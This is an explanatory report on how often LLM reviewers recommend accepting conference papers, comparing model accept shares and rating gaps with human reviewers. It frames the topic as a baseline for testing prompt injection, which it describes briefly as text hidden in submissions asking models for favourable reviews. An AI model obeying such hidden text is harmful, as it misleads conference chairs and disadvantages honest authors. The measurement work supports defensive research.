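# Acceptance bias in language-model reviewers of scientific papers, and how to measure it before testing for prompt injection

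## What it means for a reviewer to be biased toward acceptance

Acceptance bias is a reviewer's tendency to recommend accepting more papers than a fair standard of comparison supports. Human reviewers can have it, but the recent interest comes from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have repeatedly found that LLMs recommend accepting most of the papers they are asked to review. Nearly all the evidence concerns machine-learning conferences, where researchers in that field publish their work much as those in other fields publish in journals. Interpreting this evidence requires a few terms and some knowledge of how human reviewers judge the same papers.

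### How a conference reaches a decision

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they were reviewed. At least three reviewers read nearly every paper, and each wrote a review and gave an overall rating. The authors replied, and the reviewers discussed the paper. An area chair, who oversees a batch of submissions, then recommended a decision, and more senior chairs tried to keep decisions consistent across batches. The conference accepted 2,334 papers, or 25.6%.

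Ratings ran from 1 to 10. The form defined 6 as "marginally above the acceptance threshold" and 5 as marginally below it, so 6 was the *accept threshold*, the lowest rating that counts as a recommendation to accept. Scales and thresholds vary between venues and years. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, offered its 2024 reviewers six ratings (1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10), with 6 as borderline accept, according to Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025). Its 2027 form has only four, from clear rejection to clear acceptance, with 3 as the threshold. The threshold can also affect how a paper is handled during review. Under CoRL's *Instruction for Reviewers*, a robotics paper without a single "weak accept" becomes a candidate for rejection before its authors can reply.

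Ratings alone do not determine whether a paper is accepted. At ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the computational-linguistics conferences, an area chair summarizes the reviews and discussion in a meta-review, and the program committee uses the reviews and meta-review to make its decision. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) add in *Review Arcade* that chairs also consider outlying scores and the number of competing papers. Human ratings and human decisions are therefore different, and a model can be compared with either.

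An *LLM reviewer* is a large language model prompted to read a paper and return a written review with a rating. Some conferences use them officially. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, supplied machine-written reviews alongside the human ones in 2026. Individual reviewers submit many more machine-written reviews. A detection tool labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

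Prompt injection means placing text in a document so that a model reading it follows the author's instruction. In a submission, the instruction asks for a favourable review, and most conferences forbid this and reject the paper if they find it. A test of injection counts verdicts that flip from reject to accept, so the tester first needs to know how many papers the model accepts without injected text.

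### Ten papers

Suppose a committee accepts three of ten papers, and an LLM reviewer rates seven of the same ten at or above the accept threshold.

| | Committee accepted | Committee rejected | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Model rejects | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All papers | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The committee's decision is here the *reference verdict*, the human judgment with which one compares the model. It could equally be a mean human rating or a single human review. The *base rate* is the fraction of papers that the reference verdict accepts, 30%. The *accept share* is the fraction of the model's ratings on the accept side, 70%. The model also accepted all three of the papers that the committee accepted, which makes its *true-accept rate* 100%, and four of the seven that the committee rejected, which makes its *false-accept rate* 57%. One equation ties the four quantities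 together:

accept share = base rate × true-accept rate + (1 − base rate) × false-accept rate

or, with these numbers, 0.70 = 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.70 × 0.57.

The equation shows why we can learn little from the accept share alone. Another model could also accept seven papers: two of the three the committee accepted and five of the seven it rejected. Its accept share would still be 70%, but its true-accept rate (67%) would be slightly below its false-accept rate (71%), so it would do about as well as a coin weighted to accept 70% of the time.

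These figures depend on the reviewer's severity and discrimination. *Severity* is how high or low its ratings are overall, regardless of how it ranks the papers. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate stronger papers from weaker ones. At a given threshold, it appears as the gap between the true-accept and false-accept rates, which is 43 points for the model in the table and about zero for the coin. The term severity comes from educational measurement, where examiners have long known that two markers can rank essays equally well and still disagree about who passes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found the same in twelve language models that graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart.

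The program chairs of NeurIPS 2014 had already put the distinction into a formula for human reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, write the rating that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum:

rating(*i*, *j*) = *f*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + *e*(*i*, *j*)

Here *f* is the part of the paper's quality on which reviewers agree, *b* is the reviewer's severity, or personal offset in using the scale, and *e* is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. A large *b* shifts all the papers relative to the threshold without changing their order, whereas a large *e* ruins the reviewer's ability to tell better papers from worse ones.

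### Three different complaints

People who call a model biased toward acceptance may mean that its accept share is high, that its average rating exceeds the human average, or that it is a *rubber stamp*. A rubber stamp accepts nearly everything, so its acceptance gives almost no information about the paper. These often occur together, which is presumably why people use the same word for all of them, but they don't have to. The ratings below are invented. They cover ten papers on the 1-to-10 scale with a threshold of 6, ordered from the committee's least favourite to its favourite. Reviewer A is the model from the earlier table.

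| | Ratings of the ten papers | Mean | Accept share | True-accept rate | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4.7 | 30% | | |
| Reviewer A | 1, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4.7 | 70% | 100% | 57% |
| Reviewer B | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.0 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer C | 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewer D | 6, 6, 6, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 6 | 6.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

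Reviewer A accepts far more papers than the committee would, but its average score equals the committee's and its rejections are informative. Comparing means would not reveal its bias. Reviewer B scores papers 1.3 points higher than the committee but reaches the same verdict every time. This matters for interpreting published results, many of which report averages. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, a GPT reviewer gave a mean score of 7.3 and a Claude reviewer 6.1, compared with 4.3 from humans. That is a large inflation, but the means alone do not show what share of papers scored above the acceptance threshold or whether they were the right ones.

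Reviewer D is the true rubber stamp. Reviewer C has the same underlying defect, a verdict that hardly depends on the paper, but is not lenient at all. Some real models behave very much like Reviewer C. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty recent models review 24 submissions to ICLR 2027. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each gave 23 of the 24 a "2", a weak rejection. The same two models then reviewed papers that had won awards at major conferences, and they gave a 1 or a 2 in 34 of their 40 reviews of award papers they did not recognize. These models are not biased toward acceptance, but their rejections are about as uninformative as Reviewer D's acceptances.

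Reviewers like C also reveal a weakness in a popular measure, the average distance between a model's rating and the human one. On 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, Hatzel and colleagues found that the best model missed the mean human rating by 0.70 points on a five-point scale, while giving every paper a 2.5 without reading it missed by 0.64.

### Too many, compared with what?

The chairs of IJCNN 2027, a neural-networks conference, aim to accept 40% of papers, according to IJCNN's *Access the Review System*. A reviewer that accepts 40% would be on target there, but at NeurIPS 2021 it would have accepted 1.5 times the share the conference allowed. Whether a reviewer accepts too many papers therefore depends on the comparison, and at least three are in use.

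The most familiar reference point is the venue's acceptance rate. Venues set this rate partly by policy, as the IJCNN target shows, and it also depends on which submissions are counted. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) counts 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, of which 11,213, or 31%, were accepted. Authors withdrew 7,474 of the submissions before a decision, and excluding those raises the rate to 39%.

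A model's acceptance rate can also be compared with the share of individual human reviews that favor acceptance. At ICLR 2024, that share was higher than the conference's acceptance rate. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, a third-party count that also covers earlier years, puts the 2024 acceptance rate at 30.9%. In Keuper's random sample of 1,000 submissions from that year, 43% of the initial human reviews gave a score of 6 or higher. A model that accepted 43% of those papers would have seemed lenient compared with the conference's decisions, even though its rate matched that of the human reviews.

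For ICLR 2027 the corresponding share is much lower, at 23.6%. Guo reports that 18.9% of all 125,031 initial reviews gave a rating of 1, 57.5% gave a 2, 22.1% gave a 3 and 1.5% gave a 4, with 3 and 4 on the accept side. The form had changed from six values to four in between, so the lower share is not good evidence that reviewers had become stricter.

The share is lower still when measured by each paper's mean human rating. Among ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, only 16% had a mean of 2.67 or more, the lowest possible mean that rounds up to 3. Averaging explains the drop from 23.6% for individual reviews. The typical rating that year was about 2.1, and one enthusiastic reviewer can give a 3 much more easily than three reviewers can average 2.67.

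A model that accepted 30% of ICLR 2027 submissions would match the conference's usual acceptance rate, exceed the accept share of individual human reviews by about six points, and accept nearly twice as many papers as have a mean human rating on the accept side. Since a model produces one review, its accept share seems most naturally compared with that of single human reviews, while the mean rating is less noisy and so a better reference for judging which papers the model accepts. Either way, the human figure has to come from the same papers the model reviewed. On Guo's 24 submissions, chosen to include equal numbers of low-, middle- and high-rated papers, 31% of human reviews were on the accept side, compared with 23.6% for ICLR 2027 as a whole.

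### How much human reviewers disagree

Human decisions, which everything above treats as fixed, vary from one committee to another. The best evidence comes from an experiment that the NeurIPS chairs ran in 2021. They picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees that did not know of the duplication. Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees reached different decisions on 203, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that the other committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that one committee had accepted. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

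The 2014 chairs had run a smaller version of the experiment, with 166 papers. Their two committees disagreed on 43 papers, and again about half of the accepted list would have changed. Huang warns that the figure 50.6% appears for both years with opposite meanings: in 2014 it is the fraction of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted, and in 2021 it is the fraction that the other committee rejected. Nobody has repeated the experiment at ICLR. Huang's simulation from nine years of public ICLR scores suggests that two committees there would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers. This may be an underestimate, since the simulated committees agreed with each other somewhat more than the real ones did in 2021.

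When the chairs asked area chairs why the two committees had disagreed on a paper, 48% of the responses were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Some of the other cases were disputes about a paper's value, and in some, one committee had found a flaw that the other missed.

Individual reviewers agree with each other less than committees do. The two committees' mean ratings correlated at 0.586 in 2021 and at 0.55 in 2014. Hatzel and colleagues find a correlation of 0.31 between individual reviewers of the same paper at ACL Rolling Review, and quote 0.18 for ICLR 2026 from Baumann and colleagues. Guo correlates one reviewer's rating with the mean of the other two at ICLR 2027 and gets 0.20. These measures differ a little, but all are low. Averaging should produce a gap of about this size between individuals and committees. If single ratings correlate at *r*, the means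 of two groups of *k* reviewers should correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is 0.58 for *r* = 0.26 and four reviewers. In the formula of Cortes and Lawrence, the shared quality *f* and the private opinion *e* contributed almost equally to the variation in ratings (1.28 and 1.27), and the personal offset *b* contributed much less (0.24).

This limits what we can expect from an LLM reviewer. If we treat one of the 2021 committees as the reviewer and the other as the reference, and count withdrawn papers as rejected, the reviewing committee has a true-accept rate of 48% and a false-accept rate of 14%. That committee had several experts, a discussion period and an area chair, so if a model misses half of the accepted papers, that doesn't show that it is worse than people. Perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the model is right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees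 would agree very well if both chose papers by the length of their reference lists.

Noise cannot push decisions steadily in one direction. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review (2026)* treats the few reviewers a paper gets as a sample from everyone qualified to review it. The average of a small sample can land far from the average of the whole pool, but it generally has no tendency to be too high or too low. The experiments support this: the 203 split decisions of 2021 divided 107 to 96 between the committees, and the 43 of 2014 divided 22 to 21. The reviewing committee in the last paragraph accepted 22% of papers, against a base rate of 23%. Reviewer A disagrees with its committee on four papers and accepts all four. That could be luck over ten papers, but not if the pattern held over several hundred.

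Noise widens the spread of ratings, and when the average paper falls below the threshold, a wider spread puts more papers above it. The same effect explains the gap between the 23.6% of single reviews and the 16% of paper means, and it is a reason not to hold a single model review to the standard of an average. But if ratings spread evenly around an average below the threshold, extra noise can raise the accept share toward one half but never past it. A model that accepts 80 or 90% of an ordinary set of submissions is therefore using the scale differently from the people who rated them.

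## How often unmanipulated models recommend acceptance

A *clean run* is a model's review of an unaltered paper. Much of what researchers know about clean runs comes from work on prompt injection. To test whether hidden text could sway an LLM reviewer, researchers first had it review the same papers without that text, and it often accepted most of them. Other clean runs come from studies that compared models with human reviewers.

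Some of these studies report how often the model recommended acceptance, and others report only average or median ratings. Neither can be calculated from the other, as the invented reviewers above illustrate.

### Accept shares

Keuper provides the widest range of clean accept shares. His random sample of 1,000 ICLR 2024 submissions excluded desk rejections and papers withdrawn before the first reviews. He converted each PDF to text with a document-reading tool and had ten models fill in a copy of the conference's review form, to imitate a careless reviewer who gives a paper to a chatbot and pastes its answers into the form.

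The prompt described ICLR as a high-ranking venue that accepts less than 25% of papers, and it required an accepted paper to be outstanding in theory, experiments and novelty. Mistral Medium still accepted 99% of the papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano each accepted 94%. GPT-5-mini accepted 54%, the closest to the human reviews' acceptance rate of 43%. With 1,000 papers, the sampling error is about three percentage points, so even this 11-point gap is probably not due to chance. A model that sees one paper at a time cannot enforce a 25% quota, but one that accepts 94% is not applying the standard in the prompt.

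Three of the ten models look strict by comparison, partly because most of their ratings were numbers that the form did not offer. Llama 3.1 accepted 14% of the papers, Qwen3 12% and DeepSeek-R1 6%. Of Llama 3.1's ratings, 56% were off the scale, most often 4, as were 60% of Qwen3's and 70% of DeepSeek-R1's. Keuper counts ratings of 6, 8 and 10 as acceptances and divides by all ratings, so off-scale ratings lower the acceptance share. Without them, the shares would be about 32% for Llama 3.1, 30% for Qwen3 and 20% for DeepSeek-R1.

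Those figures, though still below 43%, are poor evidence of high standards because the models could not follow the form. A 4 could arguably count as a rejection, since it falls between "reject" and "borderline reject", but Keuper found that the models with off-scale ratings apparently also failed to write meaningful summaries of the papers, which suggests that they did the whole task badly. Later Llama and Qwen models are also among the most lenient reviewers in the studies described below.

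The corrected shares are only rough, because Keuper's figures for another model are inconsistent. He lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with 98% acceptances and 56% off-scale ratings, which is impossible if both figures describe the same ratings and only 6, 8 and 10 count as acceptances. Pooling the clean run with his injected runs does not remove the inconsistency, so he evidently counted ratings in two different ways. The main result does not depend on this, since five of the models, including Mistral Medium, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both GPT-5 models, gave no off-scale ratings.

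Other models have been just as lenient with papers from another conference. Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, gave six OpenAI models 137 manuscripts from PeerRead, an open dataset of papers with their human reviews. Four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini) accepted more than 98% of the manuscripts. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds.

The manuscripts came from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), as Verma explains in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). The prompts used ACL's instructions to reviewers and did not mention a target acceptance rate or a tone. Each model wrote three reviews of every manuscript at each of several settings, which varied either the amount of reasoning or the randomness of the output. The 8,220 reviews covered twenty combinations of model and setting,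 so the near-total acceptance is unlikely to be a quirk of one configuration.

Whether o3 and GPT-5 are biased depends on which human figure one uses. Verma and Landrum compare the models with the human reviewers, who favoured about 67% of the same manuscripts. By that measure, o3 and GPT-5 are about as severe as the human reviewers, while the other four models accept nearly 50% more papers. In his essay, Verma instead cites the conference's acceptance rate, which was under 25%. ACL could not have let any of these models make its decisions, since each would have accepted more than two and a half times as many papers as it wanted, but the same is true of the human reviewers. The 25% also covers all submissions to ACL 2017, and the 137 manuscripts in the dataset may be better than average, which would justify a higher acceptance rate. The 67% is therefore the better figure for judging whether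 a model is more lenient than a human reviewer.

Verma and Landrum also report that all six models did extremely badly on accuracy, precision and recall. These scores presumably refer to rejections or to exact ratings, because recall normally means the true-accept rate, and a model that accepts over 98% of manuscripts cannot miss many of those that humans favoured. If they refer to rejections, o3 and GPT-5 rejected about the right number of manuscripts but largely the wrong ones, much like the weighted coin in the earlier example.

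The wording of the prompt can also change a model's accept share. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Their main prompt asked for a critical review and included, for each possible rating, a reference paper that had received that rating from all its human reviewers. The model was to give a rating only to papers at least as good as the reference for that rating. They then tried a version without references and one that asked for a tough evaluator.

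| Prompt | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 8 | Accept share (6 or more) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 82% | 6.8 |
| No reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 97% | 7.3 |
| Tough evaluator | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 80% | 5.8 |

The accept shares and means in the last two columns can be calculated from the percentages beside them. The tough prompt lowered the average by one point compared with the reference prompt, to almost exactly the human average of 5.7 in the full sample. But it lowered the accept share by only two percentage points, because most of the 8s became 6s, which still count as acceptances. Anyone who checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that the tough prompt had removed the bias.

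Zhu and colleagues also calculate that GPT-5-mini would have let through 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers in their sample, or 95.8%. This somewhat overstates the problem because they set the threshold at 5.0, which is a borderline rejection on ICLR's form. They chose it because at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters had human ratings that high. A more cautious figure can be calculated from GPT-5-mini's 82% accept share. The ratings in the table are all values from ICLR's scale, so they probably describe the ICLR papers, about half of which the conference had accepted. Even if GPT-5-mini accepted every one of those, it must also have accepted at least 64% of the rejected papers to reach 82%.

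The next table collects the accept shares. A blank means that the study gives no figure.

| Study | Model | Accept share | Off-scale ratings | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | Mistral Medium | 99% | 0% | 43% of human reviews |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 56% | |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 0% | |
| | GPT-5-nano | 94% | 0% | |
| | Ministral 8B | 89% | 7% | |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0% | |
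| | GPT-5-mini | 54% | 0% | |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 56% | |
| | Qwen3 32B | 12% | 60% | |
| | DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 70% | |
| Verma and Landrum | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, o3-mini | over 98% | | about 67%, from human reviews |
| | o3, GPT-5 | about two thirds | | |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, no references | 97% | 0% | about 50% of papers accepted |
| | GPT-5-mini, references | 82% | 0% | |
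| | GPT-5-mini, tough | 80% | 0% | |

### Rating gaps

The largest gaps between model and human ratings come from a small sample of recent papers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) took 50 random submissions to ICLR 2026, using the versions that the human reviewers had read. Authors often revise a paper in response to its reviews, so a model that reads the revised version may look lenient only because the faults have been fixed. Human reviewers rated these papers 4.3 on average, while GPT-5 rated them 6.8 and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both rated them 7.9.

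Splitting the papers by decision shows that the three models are lenient in different ways.

| | 21 accepted papers | 29 rejected papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 |

GPT-5 is severe in the wrong place but discriminates reasonably well. Its ratings correlate at 0.62 with the mean human ratings, and the difference between its ratings of accepted and rejected papers is more than half the human difference. Llama 4 Scout is about as pure a rubber stamp as one could construct. Its ratings of the rejected papers have a standard deviation of 0.19, and the only whole-number ratings that fit this and the average are twenty-eight 8s and a single 9. (A 9 was not even an option on the ICLR 2026 form, which had only even numbers.)

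GPT-5 was lenient in recommending acceptance even though it listed many weaknesses. Fichtl and colleagues split the reviews into separate concerns and counted a median of 36 in a GPT-5 review, compared with 11 in a human one. GPT-5 also raised 46% of the concerns that their classification treated as essential. The study also covers *Nature Communications*, but that half provides little evidence about acceptance because the journal's reviewers write reports without scores and the journal publishes reports only for papers it accepts.

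In an appendix to *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report asking a model to review 50 random ICLR 2024 submissions and 50 submissions that ICLR had rejected, and to rate each out of 10. The random papers averaged 7.0 and the rejected ones 6.96. The model appears to have rated papers highly regardless of quality, since a model that could tell good papers from bad ones should have rated the rejected group lower.

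Papers that ICLR rejected still averaged about 7, which is strong evidence of leniency. The result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model scores papers without regard to quality. Only about a third of the random papers would have been accepted ones, so most papers in both groups were rejected ones. If the model had rated accepted papers one point higher than rejected ones, slightly more than the gap for GPT-5 in the test by Fichtl and colleagues, the group averages would have differed by only 0.3. The standard errors of the averages are 0.26 and 0.27, so chance could easily have hidden a difference that small.

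Across 1,441 papers, Zhu and colleagues found a mean rating of 6.86 from GPT-5-mini and 5.70 from human reviewers. The model rated ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 higher than the human reviewers did, by 2.48 points, but rated those with a human average of 7.5 lower by 0.34. They conclude that the model overrates weak papers and judges strong ones more accurately.

Some of this pattern would appear with any second opinion. A paper that averaged 3.5 probably had some unusually harsh reviewers, and a new panel would tend to score it higher. If two panels agreed here as closely as the NeurIPS committees of 2021 did (a correlation of 0.586), a second human panel would give the 3.5 papers about 4.4 on average and the 7.5 papers about 6.8. GPT-5-mini gave them about 6.0 and 7.2. By this rough estimate, its scores were 1.6 points too high for the weak papers and 0.4 points too high for the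 strong ones, a smaller difference between weak and strong papers than the raw figures suggest.

By 2026, some models no longer rated papers above the human average. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models from five developers review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most of the models rated papers higher than humans did. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings exceeded the human average by 1.50 points on ICLR 2023, 1.81 on ICLR 2025 and 2.43 on NeurIPS 2022, and two Qwen models and Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated papers far above it. But GPT-5.4's ratings were about half a point below the human average on both ICLR sets, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's were below it on all three sets.

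The gap also varies between research fields. Zhu and colleagues found larger gaps in theory, optimization and the social aspects of machine learning, and Li and colleagues found them in machine-learning systems and causal reasoning. Both teams found fairly small gaps in reinforcement learning, where a method usually succeeds or fails on a standard benchmark. The teams used different models and lists of fields, so their findings suggest only that a test confined to one field might not carry over to another.

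Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three leading models. They selected 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026, matched by topic. (Orals are the few papers chosen for a talk; most accepted papers get a poster.) They removed any sign of the decision from the PDFs, then gave each model ICLR's reviewer guide and labelled rating scale, without mentioning an acceptance rate. The scale ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the accept threshold.

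Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly lenient. Its median rating for rejected papers was 6, so it recommended accepting at least half of them, and it rated 16 of them an 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers a median rating of 4, the same as the human reviewers. Their ratings of posters did not differ significantly from the human ratings, but they rated orals lower than humans did. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, and none distinguished orals from posters.

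The comparison of accepted with rejected papers may have used only half the stated sample, because its test statistics and p-values are consistent only with 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers. A finding of no significant difference is less convincing with 50 papers than with 100, although the equal medians also suggest no difference. If the smaller numbers are right, the test statistics imply that an accepted paper outscored a rejected one 79% of the time for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting ties as half. Gemini is thus a lenient reviewer, but its scores still carry some information about the paper. The corresponding figure for the mean human rating is 92%, but the chairs saw those ratings when they made their decisions.

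The following table puts the rating gaps together. The last six rows compare medians, and the rest compare means.

| Study | Papers | Model | Human rating | Model rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fichtl and colleagues | ICLR 2026, random | Llama 4 Scout | 4.3 | 7.9 | +3.6 |
| | | Qwen3-VL | 4.3 | 7.9 | +3.6 |
| | | GPT-5 | 4.3 | 6.8 | +2.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ICLR 2023, NeurIPS 2022 | GPT-5-mini | 5.70 | 6.86 | +1.16 |
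| Li and colleagues | NeurIPS 2022 | Llama 3.3 70B | | | +2.43 |
| | ICLR 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | | | +1.81 |
| | ICLR 2023 | Llama 3.3 70B | | | +1.50 |
| | ICLR 2023 | GPT-5.4 | | | −0.45 |
| | ICLR 2025 | GPT-5.4 | | | −0.54 |
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | ICLR 2026, rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| | | GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| | ICLR 2026, oral | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 8.0 | +1.5 |
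| | | GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |

### A test outside computer science

There is much less evidence from other disciplines, partly because few journals release the papers they reject. To avoid needing rejected papers, Shen, Wang and colleagues used 200 published papers on organ transplantation, 50 from each quarter of the journal rankings, in their 2026 study *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*. They asked five open models to guess which quarter each paper's journal belonged to. An unbiased model would place about 100 papers in the top half.

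Llama 3.3 placed 185 there and Mistral 155, but DeepSeek placed only 76, Qwen 2.5 57 and Gemma 2 24. These results are for papers without an author affiliation. Adding a prestigious or less prestigious one made little difference. Only two of the five models fit the view that LLMs inflate acceptance, although the researchers read their results as support for it.

All five models avoided the extremes. Of their 1,000 guesses, 100 were for the top quarter and 30 for the bottom quarter, when the correct number was 250 for each. This is *score compression*, the use of only a few values of the rating scale for almost all papers. It also appeared at the machine-learning conferences, where GPT-5-mini hardly ever gave a score outside the range from 5 to 8. A reviewer with compressed scores can look lenient or harsh, depending on whether its usual scores fall above or below the threshold. Journal rank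 is also a crude measure of a paper's quality, and all 200 papers had already passed peer review somewhere, so these results don't show how the models would treat a medical paper that deserved rejection.

### Where the results conflict

Most of the models in these studies were more generous than human reviewers, usually by the largest margin on weak papers. Score compression partly explains this larger margin, because a model that gives nearly every paper an 8 will exceed human scores most on the weakest papers. The main exceptions are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both are newer than most of the lenient models, but so is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was lenient on the same papers.

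The choice of papers may explain part of the difference. Fichtl and colleagues sampled at random, so most of their papers were rejected ones. Li and colleagues balanced their ICLR 2025 papers across three kinds of acceptance and one of rejection, which would make about three quarters of them accepted. A sample with so many strong papers makes any model that overrates weak ones look stricter. Based on the separate figures for accepted and rejected papers in the ICLR 2026 test, GPT-5's average gap would have been about 0.2 points lower, and Llama 4 Scout's about 0.5 points lower, if three quarters of the papers had been accepted. Llama would still not be a strict reviewer after a shift of that size, but the shift could account for much of the half point by which GPT-5.4 fell below humans. GPT-5.4 also rated orals lower than humans did and rejected papers about the same, so its negative gap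 does not mean it would be harsh on an ordinary batch of submissions.

The sharpest conflict is over GPT-5-mini, which accepted 54% of the papers in Keuper's test and 97% in Zhu and colleagues' test without reference papers. About half the papers in the second sample had been accepted, compared with about 31% in Keuper's, but the equation for the accept share shows that this difference is too small to explain the gap. If GPT-5-mini accepted every paper in Keuper's sample that ICLR accepted, it must have accepted about a third of the others, since 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.33 = 0.54. At those rates, it would accept 67% of an evenly split sample, which is the highest figure consistent with Keuper's result.

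Other differences between the two tests account for the remaining gap of at least thirty points. The most obvious candidate is the prompt, since Keuper's stated a low acceptance rate and demanded outstanding work. However, neither study varied that line on its own, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 94% of the same papers with it. Whatever the cause, an accept share depends on the prompt and papers as well as the model, so "54% for GPT-5-mini" is hard to interpret without them.

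GPT-5 may have behaved much the same way on the ACL manuscripts and at ICLR 2026, although it appears about as generous as human reviewers on the first and 2.5 points too generous on the second. The human reviews favoured two thirds of the ACL manuscripts, but the average human rating at ICLR 2026 was 4.3, well below the threshold of 6. A reviewer that accepted two thirds of any set of papers would therefore seem well calibrated on the ACL manuscripts and badly biased at ICLR.

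## How verdicts change between model versions, and where leniency arises

Unlike the studies above, Guo kept the papers and the prompt the same and changed only the model version. In two product lines, the share of accept verdicts fell by more than 50 percentage points.

### Twenty models, one set of papers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the twenty models between February and November 2026. The models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027 in November, after the human reviewers had posted their ratings but before the conference had made its decisions, so no model could have seen the outcome in its training data. Each received the main text of a paper, without author names, and the official review form. The prompt included instructions to calibrate scores as a typical ICLR reviewer would, without inflating or deflating them, and a reminder that the conference rejects most submissions.

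All twenty models reviewed the same 24 papers. For some models the figures cover only 22 or 23 papers, mainly because Guo excluded reviews in which the model seemed to recognize the paper.

| Product line | Accept share, by version |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6: 82%; 4.7: 46%; 4.8: 54%; 5: 17%; 5.5: 12% |
| Other Claude models | Sonnet 5.5: 8%; Haiku 5.5: 4%; Fable 5.2: 13% |
| Gemini | 3.8 Flash: 79%; 4 Argon: 33%; 4 Carbon: 8%; 4 Hydrogen: 8% |
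| GPT Sol | 5.6: 17%; 6: 29%; 6.1: 4% |
| GPT Terra | 5.6: 8%; 6.1: 8% |
| GPT Luna | 5.6: 0%; 6: 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% |
| Human reviews | 31% |

The Opus line did not become stricter with every version. Opus 4.8 accepted slightly more papers than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 accepted about as many as Opus 5. None of the eight OpenAI models accepted more than 29% of the papers.

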